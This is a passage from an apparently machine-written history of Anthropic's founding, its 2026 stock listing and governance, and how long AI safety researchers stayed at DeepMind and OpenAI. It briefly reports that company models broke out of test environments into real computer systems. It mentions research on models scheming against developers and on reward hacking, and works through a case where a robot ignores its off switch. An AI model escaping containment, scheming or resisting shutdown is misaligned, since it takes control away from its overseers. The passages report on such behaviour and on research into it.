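| Sam McCandlish | Researcher on scaling laws | Chief architect | 231.8 | $19.2 billion |
| Chris Olah | Head of the interpretability team | Head of interpretability research | 242.9 | $20.2 billion |

Only Daniela Amodei had "safety" in her title. Olah's team did safety research under another name. Dario Amodei had started OpenAI's safety team in 2016, but by 2020 he directed research across the company. Kaplan advised OpenAI but was not an employee, so there were six former employees, not the seven reported in Nolan's and other accounts.

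The group that best fits the description "the OpenAI safety team" was the alignment team that had trained GPT-3 to summarize Reddit posts. It had seven members at the end of 2020. Its leader, Paul Christiano, left OpenAI at about the same time as Anthropic's founders, but none of the seven went straight to Anthropic, so it is not literally true that the OpenAI safety team left to found Anthropic.

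Many of OpenAI's safety-minded researchers, engineers and policy staff left, along with the executives above the alignment team, while most of that team stayed for the time being. People still say that the safety team left because OpenAI had hired people who cared about safety into every kind of work, which their job titles didn't show. Brown, for example, had come as an engineer, and McCandlish reportedly began with a fellowship on the safety team before turning to scaling laws. The two Amodeis had overseen much of the safety work. Among Anthropic's early employees who weren't founders, Tom Henighan had done technical safety work, and Amanda Askell and Danny Hernandez came from the policy staff.

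Not all of the founders belong to the cohort. Dario Amodei, Olah and Brown clearly do, and McCandlish does if the report of his fellowship is right. Kaplan came in through Dario Amodei. Clark and Daniela Amodei were neither researchers nor engineers, so their involvement wasn't a result of recruiting machine learning researchers. At most five of the seven founders can be traced to that recruitment, but those five include the chief executive and the people who knew how to build GPT-3.

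All seven founders were still at the company in October 2026, nearly six years after the split. However, each of them had billions of dollars that depended on the company's success, an incentive to stay that few research teams can offer. Olah still led interpretability research, which supports his earlier classification as a safety researcher.

Some accounts count eight founders because they include Ben Mann, who has also been at Anthropic since the beginning. That is defensible for the history, but seven is the right number for questions of ownership and control. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) traces the confusion to the company itself. Dario Amodei spoke of seven founders in 2024, but Anthropic called Mann a co-founder when it opened its Singapore office in October 2026. Twelve days later, the company stated in a footnote on page 248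 of its prospectus that he is "often referred to as a co-founder" but has no part in the founders' voting group. A spokesperson said it was still fair to call him one. Mann jointly leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm.

### From $124 million to the stock market

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021, about six and a half times the average for a first large funding round. Some of the money came from people who were already funding AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to the field, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Anthropic said it would build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems", but it had no product and, as Tech Brew noted, gave few details of how it would do this.

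Anthropic had a first version of its language model, Claude, in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back and used it for safety research. The company later said it had been wary of showing abilities ahead of what the public had seen, and that it started deploying Claude once the gap had narrowed. It opened Claude to customers in March 2023.

Holding back Claude is the best example of the founders giving up a commercial advantage for their stated reasons. By the argument Oliver Habryka later made about ChatGPT, releasing Claude early might have started the same race several months sooner. But the founders' restraint lasted only until a competitor released its own chatbot, and it didn't stop the competitor. As with the staged release of GPT-2, which some of the same people had planned, the delay gained time but didn't change the direction of the field.

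Anthropic later became a very large business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and treats that growth as disappointing by the company's standards. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by the end of the year. OpenAI's announcement had predicted that the new project would focus less on products, but that prediction did not hold up.

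Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a private round in May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and it published the full prospectus on 26 October. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reported that the sale raised $81 billion, more than any earlier initial public offering, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Nine days later Nolan described the company's value as slipping closer to $1 trillion.

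Each of the seven founders sold about 1.4% of their stake in the offering. Each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million, according to Huxiu's *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026), a Chinese profile of the company. Together they sold 23,648,646 shares, which is exactly the number that Ortutay says existing holders sold, so no other holder sold shares in the offering.

### Who controls the company, and who gets the money

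The founders own about a tenth of Anthropic and have slightly more than half of the shareholders' votes. The mechanism is a single special share, called Class F, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) assigns to a company that the seven founders own together. It has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the rest of the arrangement:

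- The founders decide by majority how to vote the share. If they have no majority, it follows the split among public shareholders.
- Issuing more stock can't dilute it, and a founder could give away 98% of his or her own shares and keep a say.
- It lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days.

So four people can decide most shareholder votes at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The founders may also name ranked successors, and Dina reports the names are confidential.

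The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic created it so that people with no financial stake would oversee the company's purpose, which by law includes the long-term benefit of humanity as well as the interests of shareholders. In October 2026 the trust had one vacant seat and four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity and used to be a managing director of GiveWell; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

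None of the four made a career in AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the subject closely, thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. If he is right, the trust can check the founders only when they have lost their employees' support.

Critics of the listing worry that shareholders will now press Anthropic to put profit ahead of caution. Shareholders can't do this by voting, since the company has told them that their votes will generally make no difference, but they could sell their shares and lower the price. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has signed deals obliging it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, and a low share price would make that money harder to raise. However,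 Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing. It could afford to slow down for a while if the founders chose to, so they have a degree of responsibility for its pace that is rare in a public company.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. The founders had made some form of this pledge years earlier. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, recalls a recruiter asking him to pledge two-thirds of his shares because all the founders had done so, though he warns that he is writing from memory (Vendrov 2026, *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*). At $83 a share, 80% of the seven founders' stakes comes to about $112 billion. If 0.1% of that went to safety research, it would be more than 30 times what the whole field spent in 2015.

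The founders' pledged donations could turn out to be the recruitment's largest effect on safety, but it is too early to count them. The founders may not follow through, and they are free to spend the money on other causes. By September 2026, Dario Amodei had put 4.6 million shares into charitable funds, a little under 2% of his shares, and he keeps their voting rights.

### The break with former allies

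For most of its history Anthropic could count on the goodwill of people who worried about advanced AI, who had supplied many of its early employees and some of its money. In February 2026 it dropped a promise that had mattered a great deal to them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules linking safeguards to the power of its models, Anthropic had pledged to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. It cited competition and a lack of regulation as its reasons for dropping the pledge (Fortune, 2026). Critics said it was abandoning the identity on which its founders had built it. The change also weakened the founders' case for having left OpenAI, since any company would cite competitive pressure.

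That summer Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at the two companies, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

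Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was real but too weak for the pressure it was under, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He argued that researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making that decision on their own. Coxon was too young to have been part of the cohort, and he worked on capabilities, but he objected to the reasoning that had led Amodei to scale up GPT-3, that careful people should build powerful AI first.

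Anthropic's staff largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*), and called for a slowdown across the industry, with independent evaluators working inside the companies.

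Such candour is unusual, and it means that Anthropic and its critics disagree little about the facts. They disagree about what a person who believes these things should do. Coxon left the industry, while Hubinger and Amodei stayed because they assumed that the most advanced models would otherwise belong to people who worried less.

By the day of the listing, the argument had led to a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, where more than 100 people, including Coxon, demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps to set safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought it the company most likely to get everyone killed. That judgment partly reflects the skill of Anthropic's engineers, because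 only a company near the front of the field would be seen as such a threat.

Anthropic replied that it still held to its original aim of creating "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. At the opening bell, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control.

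It is hard to know how much this commits him to. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as promising much less. On his reading, Anthropic would admit independent evaluators regardless of what its rivals do, but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. He also found that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI helping to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In a television interview on the day of the listing, Amodei compared the company to a driver who used to do 60 miles an hour, could now do 200, and chooses 90, which is still 50% faster than before. The evaluation group METR had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

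The break is far from complete. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz himself credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still thinks it inadequate, and says Anthropic can be both the best of the alternatives and not good enough. He thinks Anthropic is well placed to solve alignment if careful engineering is enough, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if alignment needs something more. He was much more critical of a draft AI law that leaked from the company in October, which he thought might be no better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law.

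People from the safety community also kept joining Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, where he led research on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Three months later the company dropped its pledge, and few employees seem to have left since. Huxiu, in an otherwise hostile profile, puts the rate of voluntary departures at 1%, although anyone who resigned before November 2026 would have been leaving just before the largest stock market listing in history.

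## Comparing staff retention at DeepMind and OpenAI

Anthropic's 1% figure covers the whole company in one unusual year and doesn't separate safety researchers from other staff. DeepMind and OpenAI have longer records, since both had safety teams by 2016. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned publicly, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI is the worse employer, because people who stay rarely announce it.

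A fair comparison needs a complete list of names for each company and has to check every person after the same number of years. It also has to separate leaving a team from leaving the company. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated purpose, and moved all seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. These moves would count as seven departures from the team but none from the company.

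In the count below, DeepMind's "company" means DeepMind itself, not its owner, Google, because staff can leave one without leaving the other. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a plan that would transfer about 90 people who work on responsible AI from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy.

### Two papers with eight authors each

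*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small puzzles to test whether learning systems behave safely. All eight authors worked at DeepMind. The 2019 paper that applied RLHF to GPT-2 (Ziegler and colleagues) also had eight authors, all at OpenAI.

The table shows who was still at each company three, five and seven years after its paper appeared. The DeepMind paper appeared in November 2017, so its dates are November of 2020, 2022 and 2024. The OpenAI paper appeared in September 2019, so its dates are September of 2022, 2024 and 2026.

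| Person | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years | Latest dated position or move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepMind, 2017** | | | | |
| Shane Legg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Co-founder and sponsor of the safety team, DeepMind (2025) |
| Victoria Krakovna | Yes | Yes | Yes | Research scientist, DeepMind (2025) |
| Tom Everitt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety researcher, DeepMind (June 2025) |
| Jan Leike | Yes | No | No | Co-lead of alignment science, Anthropic (2024 or later) |
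| Pedro Ortega | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Founder, Daios AI (March 2026) |
| Miljan Martic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | DeepMind (2017) |
| Andrew Lefrancq | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | DeepMind (2017) |
| Laurent Orseau | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | DeepMind (2017) |
| **OpenAI, 2019** | | | | |
| Alec Radford | Yes | Yes | No | Left to do independent research (December 2024) |
| Jeffrey Wu | Yes | No | No | Left OpenAI (by August 2024) |
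| Paul Christiano | No | No | No | Head, Alignment Research Center (November 2026) |
| Geoffrey Irving | No | No | No | Left for DeepMind (October 2019) |
| Dario Amodei | No | No | No | Chief executive, Anthropic (2026) |
| Tom Brown | No | No | No | Chief compute officer, Anthropic (October 2026) |
| Daniel Ziegler | No | No | No | Redwood Research (2022) |
| Nisan Stiennon | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | OpenAI (2020) |

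Krakovna has worked on safety at DeepMind since finishing graduate school. She began with side effects and reward hacking. By 2025 she was testing whether models would scheme against their developers, partly by giving them tempting chances to misbehave, according to *Victoria Krakovna*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Everitt was still affiliated with the Australian National University when the 2017 paper appeared. In late 2020 he helped found a group that uses cause-and-effect diagrams to study the incentives of AI systems. FHI reports that the group produced four papers in major journals and conferences, and Everitt (2025) still listed himself as its leader.

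Leike moved to OpenAI in January 2021, about two months after the three-year mark, so a slightly later check would have counted him as a leaver. Ortega, who once led DeepMind's Safety Analysis team, probably counts as staying for three years because he wrote a paper with Everitt and Legg for a conference in early 2021. His own biography gives no leaving date, but he left early enough to become vice-president of research at another company, Kosen Labs, before he founded Daios. The only source for Martic is me.sh's *Miljan Martic*, an undated profile that describes him as a senior engineer and team leader at DeepMind. He may well have stayed for years, but the profile doesn't show whether he was there at any of the marks.

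The people on OpenAI's list left much sooner than those on DeepMind's. Irving left within about a month of the paper, and Amodei, Brown and Christiano had all left by early 2021. Wu stayed for almost five years.

Two well-known members of the cohort appear on neither list. Rohin Shah started a doctorate in 2014 on programs that write other programs. In his fourth year he became convinced that building safe AI was important and joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. He moved to DeepMind after finishing in 2020, and by early 2025 he was one of the four leaders of its main safety team. Richard Ngo was an engineer on DeepMind's safety team until 2020 and later worked on OpenAI's policy staff until November 2024. Adding them because they are well known would break the rule that makes the lists useful, although their effects would roughly cancel out,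 since Shah stayed and Ngo left.

### How little sixteen people can prove

The next table shows the share of the people named above who stayed. The low end of each range is the share if everyone marked "unknown" had left, and the high end is the share if they had all stayed. The team figures exclude Legg, who oversaw DeepMind's safety work as a founder of the company, and Radford, who was not on OpenAI's safety team. A renamed or merged safety team counts as the same team.

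| Years after the paper | DeepMind, company | OpenAI, company | DeepMind, team | OpenAI, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5–8 of 8 (63–100%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 4–7 of 7 (57–100%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 5 | 3–7 of 8 (38–88%) | 1 of 8 (13%) | 2–6 of 7 (29–86%) | 0 of 7 |
| 7 | 3–7 of 8 (38–88%) | 0 of 8 | 2–6 of 7 (29–86%) | 0 of 7 |

DeepMind's retention is higher at every mark, even if everyone whose status is unknown had left, but the difference could still be luck. If the employer made no difference and three of the 16 people happened to stay for seven years, the chance that all three would come from DeepMind's list is 8/16 × 7/15 × 6/14, or 10%. If seven of DeepMind's eight had stayed, the same calculation would give less than 0.1%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether Ortega, Martic, Lefrancq and Orseau stayed.

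The calculation also assumes that people decide independently whether to leave, which wasn't true at OpenAI. Amodei and Brown left to found the same company, and Christiano left within weeks of them, so one dispute may account for several of the departures. DeepMind's retention figures are higher because they include Legg, who had reasons to stay as a co-founder.

The two seven-year intervals also cover different years. DeepMind's ended in November 2024, while OpenAI's ran to September 2026 and included a period when rival companies were offering researchers very large sums. Checking both lists in the same month would remove that problem but give DeepMind's authors nearly two more years in which to leave.

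The gap is smaller if staying in AI safety at any organization counts as retention. At least four of DeepMind's eight stayed in the field for about seven years, including Leike, who continued alignment research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. At least two of OpenAI's eight, Christiano and Irving, did the same. Irving later left DeepMind for a government post. Amodei is a third if running Anthropic counts as safety work.

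### Hilton's count and Lempel's reply

Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (August 2022) gives a better list for OpenAI. Hilton worked there at the time and was defending the company against the belief that most of its alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Of the seven people on the alignment team at the end of 2020, he found four still at OpenAI 20 months later and none at Anthropic.

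Four of the seven stayed, or 57%, but this was over a short interval. If people had kept leaving at the same rate, a little over a third of the team would have remained after three years. That is closer to the 25% for the 2019 paper than to DeepMind's minimum of 63%. The two OpenAI figures aren't independent, however, because four people appear on both lists.

The overlap does help establish whether Stiennon left. Hilton's seven were everyone who wrote the 2020 paper on summaries except Amodei and Radford. Christiano and Ziegler had left, so only one other person can have gone. Long Ouyang, Wu and Ryan Lowe were running the InstructGPT project in 2022, so that person was either Stiennon or Chelsea Voss. OpenAI credited Voss for work on GPT-4 the following year, so it was almost certainly Stiennon.

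Howie Lempel, then at 80,000 Hours, replied that Hilton's statement was literally true but that things might look different if people were weighted by seniority. He listed executives, team leaders and policy staff who had left OpenAI, most of them for Anthropic. Oliver Habryka made a similar point, adding that some of the safety-minded people who left had gone to Redwood Research or set up on their own.

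Lempel acknowledged that he had almost no inside knowledge of OpenAI, had compiled his list partly from LinkedIn, and had recorded new hires less carefully than departures, though he did mention Leike and Ngo. He added that staff often can't discuss why a colleague left, so silence from Hilton would not confirm Lempel's account. Hilton added a note to his post saying that the count wasn't meant to give a complete picture of the split.

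Hilton's method is right for measuring retention because it starts with everyone on the team. But Lempel was asking how much influence over safety OpenAI had lost, and a count that treats seven people as equals can't measure that. Hilton's own post gives the best example of what such a count misses. Several members of Chris Olah's interpretability team stayed at OpenAI after he left, but most of them stopped working on interpretability, and most of that research ended.

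Altman and Murati reviewed a draft of the post, which gives some reason for caution. In December 2023 Hilton said his main regret was bringing up the split with Anthropic at all. In March 2026 he warned that many of his claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. The count of seven is still usable, since both people who objected to his use of it accepted the numbers.

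### The departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever. Ten months later Fortune (2024) reported that both were leaving, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever did not publicly criticize OpenAI's approach to safety.

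Leike went to Anthropic, where he became one of the leaders of alignment research, according to MATS's *Jan Leike*. He appears in a retention table as a loss for two companies, but his research subject hardly changed between 2017 and 2024.

More staff left during the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. He told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that nobody had organized the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

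That is a loss of almost half in a matter of months. Kokotajlo gave round numbers and no list, and he had left before many of the others, although he still had friends inside. Goldman's article makes his estimate more credible because it names ten people besides Kokotajlo who left, including Wu, Schulman, Leike and Sutskever. If all ten were among his original 30, they would account for most of the 14 departures.

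The 2024 departures are better evidence about OpenAI than about the researchers recruited between 2015 and 2019. Six of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper had already left by the start of 2024, and some of those who left that year, like Kokotajlo, had joined much later. Resignations continued after the summer. Nolan (2025) reported the departure of Steven Adler, who called the race to build general AI a very risky gamble.

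OpenAI continued to do safety research. Some of Kokotajlo's 16 had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, later said that about 200 people worked on safety there and that other teams had taken on some of the superalignment research, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. His total includes people who build filters, test models before release and write the rules for their behaviour, so comparing it with Kokotajlo's 16 does not show that the team had recovered.

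### Growth at DeepMind

By contrast, DeepMind's safety researchers reported that their teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. One of them estimated the total at 30 to 50 people, depending on which groups were counted. This excluded people who worked on the safety of current products.

Together the two percentages mean growth of about 90% (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90). A team of 40 in the summer of 2024 would have had about 21 people at the beginning of 2023. It could have reached 40 by keeping all 21 and hiring 19, which is 100% retention, or by losing ten and hiring 29, which is 52% retention.

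At OpenAI, growth in headcount was a poor guide to retention. Three of the seven people on the alignment team at the end of 2020 had left by 2022, yet Hilton estimated that the company had about 30 alignment researchers that year. Anyone who looked only at growth would have thought OpenAI's alignment work was going very well, two years before almost half the people doing such work resigned.

The growth of DeepMind's safety team shows that Google was willing to pay for more safety researchers and that candidates were willing to join. It also gave experienced members of the cohort more influence, since people like Shah were choosing and training the new staff. By early 2025 DeepMind was advertising jobs again, and the team said a shortage of people was by far its biggest constraint. This suggests that the team did not expect to shrink, but it is also consistent with heavy turnover.

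### DeepMind's losses in 2026

By 2026 DeepMind was having trouble keeping researchers in general. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the latest 12 months went to Anthropic.

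A company can improve its ratio of hires to departures by hiring faster, even if just as many people leave, so these ratios don't measure retention. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year. At 5.7 hires for each departure, that implies annual departures equal to roughly a fifth of the staff at the start of the year. The same calculation gives about 7% for Anthropic. Both results are rough because the growth rates and the ratios cover different periods, but OpenAI's healthy-looking ratio is consistent with considerable turnover.

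Zeki also tracked all 29 people named on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. About five years later, 13 had left and 16 (55%) were still at the company. That is near the middle of the 38–88% range for the safety paper after the same interval. The safety researchers may therefore have stayed because DeepMind kept people generally, rather than out of special loyalty to the safety team.

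Zeki's analysis does not report on the safety team separately, but two researchers resigned from it in September 2026. Josh Engels warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (2026). Bilal Chughtai, another DeepMind researcher, warned that AI might be advancing faster than alignment research, according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026). The loss was small for a group that had at least 30 members two years earlier. Their reasons are more telling, because they resemble the complaints that people had been making about OpenAI since 2020. By contrast, the staff who spoke to Nolan about the wider losses mostly blamed rival offers, low morale and Google's position in the race.

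The transfer of the responsibility team in the same month is harder to interpret. Far more people moved than resigned, and some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. A retention figure for Google would not show this change.

### Why OpenAI lost more people

Disputes with the leadership are the best-documented cause of departures from OpenAI. They contributed to the departures that led to Anthropic's founding, and Leike gave one as his reason for resigning in 2024. Kokotajlo had been thinking of leaving before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. When Altman returned and three board members who cared about the safety of advanced AI were removed, he felt there was no turning back. Different people made the same complaint several years apart, which is some evidence for it, though people who resign have an interest in giving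 principled reasons. DeepMind's safety team had no comparable public quarrel with the company's founders, one of whom sponsored the team.

OpenAI's unusual structure probably made such disputes worse. A non-profit board had the final say over the company, and investors signed documents acknowledging that it might never make a profit. Its charter also promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival close to building general AI and would help it instead. Someone who joined because of these promises had a good reason to leave if the promises seemed to be weakening. DeepMind had belonged to Google since 2014, so its researchers on the 2017 paper already knew they were working for a large advertising company.

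Geography may have helped DeepMind keep its safety researchers. Its safety jobs were still in London in 2022, and in 2022–23 the company made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A safety researcher who wanted to leave DeepMind but stay in London therefore had few other employers to choose from, whereas one at OpenAI could join Anthropic or Redwood without relocating. By 2025–26, DeepMind's share of regional hiring had fallen to 18.6% as rivals expanded. Its staff losses rose over the same years, as one would expect if a lack of alternatives had been keeping people there. But distance did not stop the people with the best offers. Leike left London for California when the market was still small, and Irving moved the other way.

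Contracts are a possible explanation, but there is very little evidence for it. California law voids most clauses that forbid employees to join a competitor, while English courts will enforce reasonable ones. Such a clause could make it harder to leave DeepMind, but it would usually only delay a move by months. It might therefore affect the three-year figure, but it could hardly explain why Krakovna and Everitt were still there after seven years.

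How closely the safety teams were tied to product work probably matters more. OpenAI's alignment team improved the models that the company sold, so product decisions also affected the team's computers, staff and deadlines. DeepMind's safety researchers were further from the business. In 2022 a member of its alignment team could start almost any project by persuading a manager that it would reduce the danger from AI and finding enough colleagues to help. Others at DeepMind lost such freedom after ChatGPT was released. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

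The difference in subject also affected what the authors could do elsewhere. People who had trained large language models in 2019 had a rare skill that investors would soon pay for, while experience designing puzzles on a ten-by-ten grid was less useful for starting a company. Some of OpenAI's losses may therefore reflect how valuable its safety researchers had become, whatever they thought of their employer. On balance, the disputes explain when people left OpenAI, but so many had somewhere attractive to go because of their skill with language models. London's small market is a plausible reason for DeepMind's stability in the early years, but two lists of eight people are too small a sample to separate its effect from that of other factors.

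### Whether low turnover is a good sign

Safety research benefits when researchers stay. Everitt's group on incentives was still active almost five years after he helped found it, and Krakovna could move from simple puzzles to the behaviour of real models without changing employers. Long service also helps people train others. In early 2025 about ten members of DeepMind's team were supervising researchers outside the company, and over the previous year they had helped about 50 of them produce about 25 papers. The collapse of interpretability at OpenAI shows how much damage losing one leader can do, even when most of that leader's team remains.

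A team can also keep its staff because they are comfortable or have stopped objecting. Kokotajlo warned that people inside an AI company learn what counts as a reasonable view from their colleagues and their own incentives. He thought it would not be surprising if they concluded that humanity would be better off with their company in the lead. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research, argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all shifted the idea of alignment towards making models more capable. Its author admits to once voting down a criticism of such work for fear that it would turn OpenAI against the alignment community. If that history is right, low turnover kept talented people doing the wrong work.

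High turnover can do some good too. The public learned more about OpenAI's priorities from Leike's resignation than it might have from several more years of his quiet research there, and people who leave can take what they know to organizations with fewer commercial pressures. Kokotajlo regretted not leaving OpenAI sooner, though he also thought he had learned a lot and probably done some good there. A person can reasonably believe both, so it is hard to classify a resignation as a success or a failure.

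The argument for staying is strongest when researchers can show that their presence changed what the company does. DeepMind's team points to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's published rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. The first version came out before governments and companies agreed in Seoul in May 2024 that developers should publish such rules. To get it approved, researchers had to persuade many people outside the safety team. Outsiders could not have done this work, and newcomers would have found it difficult. But a company can rewrite its rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so the researchers who got the framework approved may have to stay to defend it.

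## Those who became professors

Professors can publish without an employer's approval and train students who go on to work in many places, but they don't help set a company's safety rules. At least four members of the cohort took faculty posts and still held one in 2026: Jacob Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jaime Fernández Fisac and David Krueger. Aditi Raghunathan, the former Open Philanthropy fellow now at Carnegie Mellon, is arguably a fifth.

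### Four routes to a faculty post

Steinhardt was at Stanford when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. He also worked as a research scientist at OpenAI and helped organize workshops and reading groups on alignment, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025). His thesis was about learning from data that may be untrustworthy, and he now studies reward hacking, human values and the oversight of systems too large for one person to understand. In July 2026 he was an associate professor at Berkeley and ran Transluce, a non-profit laboratory he co-founded, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. He has also been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, so he may have influenced which other researchers it funded.

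Hadfield-Menell turned to safety during his doctorate at Berkeley, which he began in 2013. His supervisors were Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, according to *Our People*, the staff and alumni list of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). In 2016 the four described a game in which a robot tries to help a person but has to learn from them what would help. A year later they used a similar game to ask when a robot would let someone switch it off.

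Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth nothing. Waiting for the owner to decide is worth 6 points (0.6 × 10) if the owner allows the action only when it is good. A robot that is already certain gains nothing by waiting, so it accepts the off switch because it is uncertain about its goal. The argument also assumes a competent owner, because the robot would do better to ignore the switch if the owner made the wrong decision more than 40% of the time.

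CHAI (2021) announced the appointments of Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Karthika Mohan, a postdoctoral researcher in causal inference, at Oregon State University. By July 2026 Hadfield-Menell was an associate professor. On his page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he says his Algorithmic Alignment Group studies the internal workings of AI systems, learning from human feedback and ways for society to oversee AI. One of the group's 2025 papers returns to games in which a machine has to find out how to assist someone.

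Fernández Fisac also began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2013, but on keeping robots from hitting things. He worked with Hadfield-Menell and others on a version of the 2016 game in which the person deliberately teaches and the robot knows it, according to CHAI's *Jaime Fernandez Fisac*. He then worked on self-driving cars at Waymo and joined Princeton in August 2020, according to his Safe Robotics Lab. In 2023 he co-founded a start-up that makes delivery robots, according to his own page, *Jaime Fernández Fisac*. He was still an assistant professor at Princeton in May 2026.

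His work places him in the cohort more clearly than his motives do, since anyone who designs robots has to stop them hurting people. But CHAI reports that he hoped work on safe robots would also help with the long-term problem, and his recent research supports this. In April 2026 a conference accepted a paper by one of his students on misalignment caused by RLHF.

Krueger needed no persuading, as he was already worried about AI as a graduate student. He worked with DeepMind's safety researchers as an intern in 2018, became an assistant professor at Cambridge in 2021 and moved to Montreal in 2024. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists him in 2026 as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. His technical work covers how neural networks learn and generalize, how alignment fails and how algorithms manipulate people, according to MATS's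 *David Krueger*. Since 2025 he has also run a campaigning organization.

### Established professors who turned to safety

Dragan, Roger Grosse and Sam Bowman were already professors when they took up safety, and all three now work for AI companies as well. Only Dragan took up safety early enough to belong to the cohort.

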